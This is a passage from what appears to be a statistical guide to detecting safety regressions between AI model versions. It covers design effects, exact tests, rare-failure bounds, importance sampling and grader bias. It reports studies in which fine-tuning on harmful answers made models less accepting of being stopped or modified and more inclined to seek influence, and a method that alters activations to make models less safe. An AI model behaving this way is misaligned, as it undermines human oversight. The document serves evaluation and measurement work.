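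The normal cutoff can produce too many false alarms when there are few clusters. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend a correction for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters in total. In simulations from *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Slopes in Cluster Randomized Trials*, the normal cutoff led to false alarm rates of up to 7.3% with relatively few clusters, and a t cutoff based on the number of clusters brought the rates close to 5%.

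The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that t tests on averaged data disregard the data's nested structure. Its *HiBayES* framework instead uses a multilevel model, which estimates the variation at every level (repeated answers, items, subdomains and domains) together. The objection to averaging is strongest when clusters differ in size or when there are several levels. When UK AISI compared two models, though, the multilevel model and the t tests suggested similar differences. For a single comparison with clusters of equal size, averaging loses little and is much easier to plan for.

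### Clustering in published benchmarks

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, first treating all questions as independent and then allowing for clusters. The clustered calculation does not require assuming a value for r. It adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions.

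| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Questions | Clusters | Standard error, ignoring clusters | Standard error, with clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

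A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide roughly as much information as 1,030 independent ones. A nominal 95% confidence interval that ignored the passages would contain the true score only about 48% of the time. These figures are for single models. The ratio may be much smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage that is hard for both versions raises the correlation between scores but adds nothing to the differences between versions.

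Kotawala measured the intraclass correlation of the differences between models on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects have about 859 questions each. The median was only 0.001 for the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten, but because each subject has so many questions, even that correlation nearly doubles the number of questions needed.

The most striking case was the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, which were 6.6 points apart. Confirming that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent. But a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. The intraclass correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

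By the check from Hemming and colleagues, no number of questions from the existing 14 subjects would be enough, because 432 multiplied by 0.036 is about 15.6, which is more than 14. The 13,621 questions would have to come from about 16 subjects of the usual size, or 18 after the correction for degrees of freedom.

Kotawala's result also depends on how the questions are clustered. With each subject as a cluster, six of the nine pairs had too few questions, compared with four when all questions were treated as independent. That number was five when each subject was split in half, nine when questions were grouped by difficulty, and four, as expected, when they were grouped at random.

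The right grouping depends on the population the evaluator has in mind, so statistics alone can't settle it. Treating subjects as clusters assumes that the 14 subjects are a sample of all the subjects that could have been included. If the evaluator cares about exactly these 14, in these proportions, differences between them are not sampling noise, and the correction is far too severe. In a safety evaluation, ten kinds of harm named in a policy are usually the complete list, so they are not clusters. But the requests within each kind are a sample of everything users might ask, so variants of one request form a cluster.

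### Kaplan's test for drift in behaviour

Kaplan applied these ideas to a safety question: whether further training had made a model less aligned. The study used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B normally reasons before replying but has a setting that turns this off, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always replies directly. Each answered three sets of prompts:

- 30 questions on self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, with six paraphrases each
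- 30 questions on oversight, which test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, also with six paraphrases each
- 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases.

Every version answered every prompt twice, and a third model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled the answers. Kaplan paired the answers by prompt and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with replacement 10,000 times. This keeps each question's paraphrases together, so the intervals are based on 30 independent questions rather than 180 prompts.

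Comparing the two sets of answers from the same version gave 2 false alarms in 40 on the self-interest prompts and 1 in 80 on the other two sets of prompts. This null test is a good check on the randomness of answers, but it can't show whether the allowance for clusters is correct. On each prompt, both samples have the same probability of an unsafe answer, so the expected difference is zero on every prompt and there is no item variance for paraphrases to share. An analysis that wrongly treated all 180 prompts as independent would pass the same test.

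The clusters did matter in the real comparisons, where design effects ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. Some of the largest occurred where training had changed behaviour most, because some questions shifted more than others. Each question contributed 12 paired answers (six paraphrases, each answered twice), so a design effect of 3.0 implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.18. At that correlation, adding more paraphrases per question would reduce the standard error by at most 15%, while using four times as many questions would halve it.

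Kaplan also attributed 73% to 96% of the noise to the models' own randomness and 2% to 16% to the grader. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better grader would, which follows from these figures. Where the design effect is close to 1, collecting more answers to the existing questions would help almost as much as adding questions, without the work of writing them.

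### What 30 questions can detect

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable difference as 2.8 standard errors, the multiplier from the normal formula. These are the results, in percentage points, for comparisons that found little or no change:

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
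| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

With 30 independent units, the noncentral t distribution requires a μ of 2.90 rather than 2.80. The figures for self-interest and oversight should therefore be about 3.5% higher, at 3.3 points instead of 3.2 and 11.2 instead of 10.8. Using 2.80 makes too little difference to matter here, but counting 180 units instead of 30 does matter.

The 35 harmful requests were far worse for detecting a regression than the 30 self-interest questions, although they provide slightly more independent units. Two differences explain this, and they matter about equally when Qwen reasons. Each harmful request has only two paired answers to average, compared with 12 for each self-interest question. After training on correct advice, Qwen also refused only about 79% of the harmful requests but gave the aligned answer to about 97% of the self-interest prompts,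 and results vary more at 79% than at 97%. Paraphrases help much less than new questions, but they still help considerably.

With reasoning on, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice alone. Many developers would want to know about a fall of that size, but with 35 requests it was within the noise. At the precision in the table, reliably detecting it would take about 100 requests.

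There are also far too few self-interest questions to detect the running example's one-point rise. The number needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting that rise would take about 310 questions for Qwen with reasoning on and about 3,500 for the noisiest Llama comparison.

Other studies have used even fewer questions. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and notes that a well-known evaluation by Betley and colleagues had eight questions. Eight questions could be enough only if the intraclass correlation were below 0.002, according to the check for a limited number of clusters. Thousands of answers to eight questions can show that a model has changed on those questions, but they provide little evidence about others.

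### The regression that appeared only with reasoning off

To test whether the method detects real changes, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of further training. The table gives the fall in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

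| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

Qwen showed no detectable change with reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained model was already 30 points less aligned at 75%. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drop in alignment at 75% from 21 points to 5.

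The evaluator could find the 30-point fall only by sampling answers with reasoning off. More questions with reasoning on would not have exposed it. If the 1.2-point fall with reasoning on was real, about 210 questions would have been enough to detect it reliably, but a million would still have given an estimate near 1.2 points, because the model's behaviour changed by only that much in that setting. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning on and off. Splitting a fixed budget of answers between the two settings makes each comparison less precise, but that would hardly have mattered for a fall of 30 points.

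The computer that runs the test can also introduce an error that more items don't reduce. Kaplan found that readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions, as much as the smallest change the self-interest questions could detect. The clearest difference between sessions was 2.8 points. Most of it disappeared when Kaplan set aside answers that took no position, so the grader's handling of unclear answers may have been partly responsible. If the old version runs in one session and the new version in another, any difference between the sessions affects every item alike and becomes part of the observed difference between versions. Kaplan avoided this in the comparisons with reasoning off by running both versions on the same server.

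## Rare failures and exact tests

The noncentral distributions are smooth curves, but failures come in whole numbers. With five flips, the absolute value of McNemar's z can only be 0.45, 1.34 or 2.24, so a smooth curve doesn't give the right probability of exceeding 1.960. An evaluator who expects only a few flips should calculate the probabilities from the counts.

### The minimum number of flips

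If the two versions are equally safe, the probability that all m flips are newly unsafe is 1/2^m, which is 6.25% for four flips and 3.1% for five. An exact one-sided test therefore needs at least five flips, all newly unsafe, to reach significance at the 5% level. A two-sided test doubles the probability, so it needs at least six. An evaluator who runs a separate two-sided test for each of ten kinds of harm, each at the 0.5% level, needs at least nine flips in one kind.

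These minimums apply only if no item becomes newly safe. One newly safe item raises the two-sided requirement from six newly unsafe items to eight, and two newly safe items raise it to ten.

The minimum of six changed results is the same for any number of items, so it matters most for small sets. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) compared ways of making AI agents more reliable by resampling or checking their answers, using 60 tasks of each kind. Six changed results out of 60 is ten percentage points. If a method truly improved 5% of tasks and harmed none, three of the 60 tasks would improve on average, and the test would detect the effect only 7.9% of the time. The test would need 157 tasks for 80% power.

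Sethi also found that one experiment could not have produced a significant result, however well the method worked. On 60 mathematics problems, the unaided model made only four mistakes. A method that replaces wrong answers and leaves right ones alone could therefore change at most four results, which gives a two-sided p-value no lower than 0.125.

In a safety evaluation, this limit makes improvements harder to detect than regressions. If the old version fails 4 of 200 items, an update can make 196 items newly unsafe but only four newly safe. The evaluation could detect a large regression, but four items are too few to show that an update had fixed the old version's failures.

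The exact test, like the ordinary one, needs a larger difference when there are more flips. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents' authorization decisions on 45 paired scenarios, tabulates its sensitivity by the number of flips. For a significant result, its exact two-sided test requires six of six flips to go the same way, nine of ten, or fifteen of twenty. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 12 percentage points with six flips, 19 with ten and 27 with twenty.

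### Calculating the power exactly

Let f be the flip rate and q the share of flips that are newly unsafe. The exact power for n items comes from adding up over every possible number of flips, m:

1. Calculate the probability that exactly m items flip, which is C(n, m) × f^m × (1 − f)^(n − m). Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.
2. Find k, the smallest number of newly unsafe items that makes m flips significant.
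3. Calculate the probability that at least k of the m flips are newly unsafe, by adding C(m, b) × q^b × (1 − q)^(m − b) for every b from k to m.
4. Multiply the results of steps 1 and 3, and add the products for all m.

For the running example with 200 items, f is 2.6% and q is 69%, so a set contains 5.2 flips on average. The two-sided exact test gives:

| Flips | Probability of this many | Newly unsafe items needed | Chance of reaching that number | Contribution to power |
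|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 58.0% | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 15.4% | 6 | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 11.4% | 7 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 7.3% | 8 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 4.2% | 8 | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 9 | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| 11 or more | 1.6% | 10 or more | varies | 0.2% |

The power is 4.2%, but the noncentral chi-squared distribution predicts 14%. More than half of all sets have too few flips to give a significant result in either direction.

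### Exact, mid-p and unconditional tests

Most of the gap between 14% and 4.2% comes from the choice of test. The 14% prediction is for the ordinary McNemar test, in which four flips in one direction are significant because they give a z of 2.0. Applying the same four steps to the ordinary and mid-p versions shows how they compare at 200 items. The false alarm rates assume the same flip rate, with flips equally likely in either direction.

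| Test | Fewest flips for a significant result | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary McNemar | 4 | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| Exact | 6 | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The exact test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, but its actual rate is 1%, because it keeps the rate at or below 5% for each number of flips separately, and with five or fewer flips the rate is zero. A one-sided exact test, the kind Kübler and colleagues use, has about 9% power here.

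An exact unconditional test avoids this waste by controlling the false alarm rate over all sets of n items, including those with few flips. It ranks every possible result by McNemar's z. For each possible flip rate, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The largest of these probabilities is the p-value. This takes more computation than the other tests, but software can do it.

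Whether a result is significant can depend on the choice of test. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of 21 children tested for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition and one lost it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, the mid-p test 0.039, the unconditional test 0.035 and the ordinary test 0.034.

They also calculated false alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of set size, failure rate and correlation. The ordinary test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of them, but by at most 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, although nothing guarantees this. The average rate was 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for mid-p and 3.7% for the unconditional test.

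The argument for the exact test is that evaluators should assess the evidence given the number of flips they observed. Four flips are weak evidence even if all four go the same way, and the rarity of false alarms in other sets doesn't make that evidence stronger. The argument against it is that evaluators choose the test before seeing any flips, and an average false alarm rate of 1% is of little benefit when it halves the power. The mid-p test seems the better default where missing a regression is worse than a false alarm.

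The difference shrinks slowly as the number of flips grows. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions and a target of 80% power, the exact test had a median power of 76% and the mid-p test 79%. With 544 flips between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, the exact p-value was still 0.054, compared with 0.049 for the ordinary test. Subtracting one from the difference between the two flip counts approximates the exact test well. By that approximation, the running example needs about 2,240 items for 80% power, about 200 more than with the ordinary test.

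### When a larger difference gives a smaller statistic

Many evaluators compare versions with logistic regression, which models the log odds of failure, ln(p/(1 − p)). Software usually reports a Wald test, which divides the estimated difference in log odds by its standard error. When each version answers its own set of items, that standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of four counts (safe and unsafe answers for each version). As a count approaches zero, its reciprocal grows rapidly, so the standard error can grow faster than the estimated difference.

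Suppose each version answers 1,000 items and the new version fails 30. The table shows what happens as the old version's failures become rarer. For comparison, the last column gives the square root of Pearson's statistic.

| Old version's failures | Wald z | Pearson z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 4.74 |
| 1 | 3.37 | 5.25 |
| 0 | undefined | 5.52 |

The evidence of a regression gets stronger down the table, but the Wald statistic falls after the second row. When one version has no failures, the estimated difference is infinite. Software typically stops at a large finite estimate with a very large standard error and reports a p-value close to 1.

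Statisticians call this the Hauck-Donner effect, after Hauck and Donner, who described it in 1977. Yee (2020) proves in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* that in a two-by-two table it requires a difference in log odds of at least 2, or a factor of at least 7.4 in the odds. A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% is far too small to cause it, but a change from almost never failing to sometimes failing can. Yee also shows that likelihood-ratio and score tests, including Pearson's, are not affected. A power calculation based on the noncentral chi-squared distribution does not account for the effect, because it assumes that the statistic keeps growing with the difference.

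### When the old version never fails

A version that passes every item may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. With 1,000 clean items, the bound is 0.3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Doctors know the approximation as the "rule of three". According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), medical writers have recommended it for reporting complications that have not yet occurred.

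When there are no failures, the usual standard error formula gives zero, so a normal interval has no width. Bootstrapping the items doesn't help, because every resample also has no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against both normal and bootstrap intervals for small evaluations. Sethi had the same problem with flips. One method changed no results across 26 distinct tasks, so a bootstrap would have put its effect at exactly zero. However, the bound allows a flip rate of up to 10.9%, and therefore an average effect of up to 10.9 points.

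Normal confidence intervals are still inaccurate when there are only a few failures. Kaur cites a model card for Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced harmful responses. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, whereas the normal formula gives 0.03% to 2.4%, which is too low at both ends.

A reported rate of 0% is not enough to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the number of trials and the rounding rule, 0% does not even establish that there were no failures. For example, 4 failures in 1,000 trials is 0.4%, which becomes 0% when rounded to the nearest percent.

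A clean result is weaker evidence of a lower harm rate when the rates being compared are both very low. Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

For planning, the Poisson distribution is convenient. When failures are rare and independent, the number in n items is approximately Poisson with mean np. The chance of no failures is then e^(−np), so an 80% chance of at least one requires np = 1.6. An 80% chance of at least five requires np = 6.7, and for six it is 7.9. If the old version never fails, every flip is newly unsafe, so these are the numbers of items that give an exact test 80% power:

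| New version's failure rate | To see one failure | One-sided test (five failures) | Two-sided test (six failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 670 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 1,610 | 6,720 | 7,910 |
| 0.01% | 16,100 | 67,200 | 79,100 |

A single failure proves that the new version can fail, which may be all the developer needs to know if the harm is grave enough. But it is almost no evidence of a regression. If both versions answer the same 1,000 items, and the new one fails once while the old one never fails, the one-sided p-value is 0.5.

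A single failure in the new version can be evidence of a regression if the old version has a long enough record. Suppose the old version answered 100,000 items from the same population without a failure, and the new version fails once in its first 1,000. If the two rates were equal, the failure would be equally likely to fall on any of the 101,000 answers, so the chance of it falling on one of the new version's answers would be about 1%. Stored results from earlier releases can therefore provide much stronger evidence than a rerun on a small shared set, if the items and the grading haven't changed.

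### Comparing two rare rates

Now suppose that both versions fail occasionally, the old one on 1 in 10,000 items and the new one on 2 in 10,000. The formula for separate sets of items gives

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.00015 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 items per version

Poisson reasoning explains this number. If both versions fail at the same rate, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. If the new version's rate is double the old one's, two thirds of the failures come from the new version. The comparison is again a test of whether a coin is fair, with failures in place of flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time from a fair one takes 7.85/(1/3)², or about 71 flips, and 235,000 items per version produce about 71 failures in total.

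Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 71 failures at any low rate, and the rate affects only how many items are needed to find them. With this many failures, the exact test behaves much like the ordinary one, but it is more conservative, which raises the requirement to about 255,000 items per version. Grader errors also matter at these rates, because if the grader wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 1,000, the false failures would far outnumber the real ones.

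### Raising the number of failures

Evaluators can use fewer items by choosing prompts on which the models fail more often. If harder prompts raised both failure rates in the running example tenfold, to 20% and 30%, separate sets would need 294 items per version instead of 3,827.

Rates measured on a difficult set, like those measured after dropping stable items, no longer describe ordinary use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same objection to automated red teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model fail. An update could also improve resistance to elaborate attacks while making the model fail more often on plain requests, and scores on the difficult set would improve.

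An evaluator who needs the ordinary rate can also replay past conversations with the new model, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.4 card. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When a behaviour's rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. But replaying ordinary conversations is still ordinary sampling, so it needs just as many items to catch rare failures.

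In weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, the evaluator draws items from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, then multiplies each failure by P/Q, the item's probability in the ordinary population divided by its probability under Q. The average of these weighted failures over all items drawn is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate, as long as Q gives every item that might fail some chance of selection.

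Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts are risky, the old version fails on 1% of those and the new version on 2%, and neither fails on anything else. The overall failure rates on ordinary prompts are then 1 and 2 in 10,000. If half of the sample comes from the risky prompts, about 4,640 items per version are enough, roughly one fiftieth of the 235,000 needed when sampling ordinary prompts alone.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. In this design, a failure has a weight of 0.02 on a risky prompt and 1.98 on any other prompt. One unexpected failure among the supposedly safe prompts would count as much as 99 failures on risky prompts and add about 4 in 10,000 to the estimated failure rate, twice the new version's rate. If no such failure turned up, the estimate would look precise and probably be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage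 and warns that it can make the estimator collapse even when the sample contains many failures.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, had a program learn Q from the failures it found on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. Uniform sampling would need about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

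The method has to find some failures before it can learn anything, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure. Regressions add another difficulty, because a Q learned from the old version's failures favours items that version already fails, whereas a regression consists of failures on items the old version passed. Kim and colleagues mix some ordinary sampling into Q, which limits the largest weights. An evaluator comparing versions should do the same and also learn a separate Q for the new version.

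Rare failures can also come from random variation in a model's answers to the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. To estimate such small probabilities, they altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and reweighted them to reflect how likely the original model was to give them. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk on each request more precisely without adding new requests.

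In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe one. They periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

Eshra and colleagues' method requires only the model's replies, but it also needs a graded measure of their severity. They find a severity threshold that replies to a fixed share of prompts exceed, search near those prompts for ones that produce more severe replies, and repeat. If that share is one in ten, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Pass or fail labels provide no intermediate thresholds for this process. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies, using artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading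 the resulting probabilities as rates in real use.

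## Errors made by the grader

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct, but graders miss some unsafe answers and flag some safe ones. If these errors affect both versions equally, they make a regression look smaller, so the test needs more items to detect it. If they affect one version more than the other, the test can report a regression when safety hasn't changed, and adding items makes this more likely.

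### Equal errors on both versions

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags. For a version with violation rate p,

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

If the grader has the same error rates on both versions, the two versions' flagged rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × Δ.

In the running example, a grader with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 flags 3.76% of the old version's answers and 4.64% of the new version's, so the one-point rise is measured as 0.88 points. With these flagged rates, the formula for separate sets of items gives 8,157 items per version instead of 3,827. The smaller difference multiplies the requirement by 1.29, and the extra variance from false flags multiplies it by 1.65.

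False positives increase the number of items needed more than missed unsafe answers do, because there are about 39 safe answers for every unsafe one. The evaluation would need 4,262 items per version if the grader missed 10% of unsafe answers but never flagged a safe one, and 6,950 if it caught every unsafe answer but flagged 2% of safe ones.

Geneticists have the same problem when doctors misdiagnose people in a study. *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* (Edwards, Haynes and colleagues, 2005) derives the noncentrality of Pearson's test for studies that compare patients with healthy people. In its Alzheimer's example, where 2% of the population has the disease, misdiagnosing 1% of healthy people as patients raised the number of patients needed from 486 to 921. Misdiagnosing a few patients as healthy made almost no difference. These errors affect which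 group a person is placed in, whereas a grader's errors affect the outcome. *Computing Power and Sample Size for Case-Control Association Studies* covers errors in the measured categories and, as above, calculates the noncentrality from the recorded probabilities instead of the true ones.

False positives raise the number of items needed most when failures are rare. With perfect labels, detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000 takes about 235,000 items per version. If the grader flags 1 in 1,000 safe answers and catches 90% of unsafe ones, detecting the same doubling takes about 2.2 million items per version.

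Grader errors hurt a paired comparison even more, because every false flag on only one of two safe answers looks like a flip. If the grader's errors on the two answers are independent, the running example needs about 6,370 shared items instead of 2,041, and 60% of the recorded flips come from items that both versions answered safely. Pairing then saves only 22% of the items per version, compared with 47% when the labels are perfect. Errors do less harm when the grader makes the same mistake on both answers, because that doesn't produce a flip.

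None of this raises the false alarm rate. The statistician Bross showed that random errors with equal rates in both groups leave that rate unchanged, and in simulations by Edwards and colleagues the false alarm rate stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the intended level.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model graders tended to label safe answers as unsafe. If the grader in the running example had a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 2%, the test would need about 25,900 items per version. Error rates from one set of answers may not apply to another, so an evaluator should measure them on answers like those in the test.

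### Different errors on each version

Now suppose an update leaves the violation rate at 2%, but the grader's FPR is 2.0% on the old version's answers and 2.5% on the new version's. It flags 3.76% of the old answers and 4.25% of the new ones. The test compares flagged rates, which really do differ, so its statistic has a noncentral distribution even though Δ is zero:

λ = n × 0.0049² / (2 × 0.040 × 0.960) ≈ 0.00031 × n

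The middle column of the table gives the resulting false alarm rate. The last column gives the power to detect the real rise from 2% to 3% when the grader's FPR is 2.0% on both versions.

| Items per version | False alarms with the uneven grader | Power with the even grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 3,827 | 19% | 48% |
| 8,157 | 36% | 80% |
| 20,000 | 71% | 99% |

An evaluator who uses enough items to detect the real regression will also get a false alarm from the uneven grader more than a third of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of items grows.

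When both versions have violation rate p, the gap between their flagged rates is p times the change in TPR plus (1 − p) times the change in FPR. At a violation rate of 2%, a change in the FPR shifts this gap 49 times as much as an equal change in the TPR. A fall in the FPR can also hide a regression. If the violation rate rises from 2% to 3% while the FPR falls from 2.0% to 1.1%, the flagged rate can stay the same, in which case adding items will not reveal the rise.

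A change in writing style alone can shift the grader's false positive rate (FPR). *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that sometimes raised the share of answers flagged by Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. One likely cause is that the method replaced flat refusals with replies that engaged with the topic, which the classifier tends to flag even when they are harmless. Many safety updates aim for this change in style. The paper also gives an example of a partly harmful reply that the classifier did not flag.

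Some models' answers are also harder to grade than others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), safety graders' accuracy varied considerably with the attack and the model under test, and answers from Qwen-3-32B tended to be easier to judge than those from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

This can reverse the result of a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader scored it 12.7 points lower and another scored it 11.5 points lower, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. These were two unrelated models on a test of knowledge, so the distortion between successive versions of one model is probably smaller. But a distortion a tenth as large would still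 be bigger than the regression in the running example.

### How far shared bias cancels

Kaplan argues that a grader doesn't have to be very accurate, or more capable than the model it grades, to detect a change in behaviour, because its biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same both times. Kaplan acknowledges that the grader will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

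The argument holds if the chance of a flag depends only on whether the answer is really unsafe, and not on which version wrote it. The evaluator can partly ensure this by using the same grader with the same instructions for both versions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 variants of a grader's instructions, and DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface wording alone. An evaluator who improves the instructions between releases should therefore regrade the old version's answers with the new instructions.

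The rest of the condition depends on the answers, so the evaluator can't guarantee it by keeping the grader fixed. Kaplan says the null test demonstrates the cancellation directly, but that test gives the grader the same model's answers twice, so it can't show how the grader would respond to a new version with a different style.

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) provides better evidence. Two different models graded the 15,822 answers in this Bengali safety benchmark. One rated 53.6% of attacks successful and the other 50.0%, but the success rates they gave to individual models had a correlation of 0.989. Most of the disagreement therefore came from one grader being stricter overall, which cancels out when the same grader scores both versions. Even with a correlation that high, any one comparison can still be off by a percentage point or two, because the models' success rates can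 differ by far more than that.

Kaplan's grader assigned a category even to replies in which the model had misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the large drops in alignment remained, but a 5-point gain after training on correct advice and a 6-point drop after training on risky financial advice were no longer significant. Uneven grading is a minor concern when the change is 30 points, but a half-point gap in the false positive rate matters a great deal when the change is one point.

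Even when the grader's bias cancels, the measured difference is smaller than the true one. On published medical answers, Kaplan's grader passed every correct answer but flagged only 77% of the harmful ones. If it was equally accurate on the models' own answers, the true gap in harmful medical advice between Qwen with and without reasoning was about 52 points, rather than the measured 40.

### Grader variance that more items can't remove

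Each grader has its own fixed bias. An evaluator who wants a result that doesn't depend on the choice of grader has to count the variation between graders as part of the noise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this variation with about 350,000 scores that nine graders gave to 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each).

Write s for the system under test, i for items, g for graders and e for what remains, including random variation between gradings. With n_i items, n_g graders and n_r gradings of each answer by each grader, the error variance of a system's average score, relative to other systems, is

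σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sg / n_g + σ²_sig / (n_i × n_g) + σ²_e / (n_i × n_g × n_r)

The difference between two systems has twice this variance. A grader's general strictness affects both systems equally, so it doesn't appear in the formula. This part of Kaplan's argument always holds. The term σ²_sg, which measures how much individual graders favour particular systems, isn't divided by n_i, so adding items doesn't reduce it.

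With one grader, the noncentrality λ therefore can't exceed the squared visible difference divided by 2σ²_sg, even with unlimited items. In the running example, the visible difference is 0.88 points, so one grader can give a λ of 7.85 only if the standard deviation of graders' relative preference for one version over the other is at most 0.31 points. If it were 0.5 points, the evaluator would need at least three graders, however many items they graded.

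Anand also expresses the limit as a ceiling on reliability, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one grader and unlimited items, reliability approaches

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sg)

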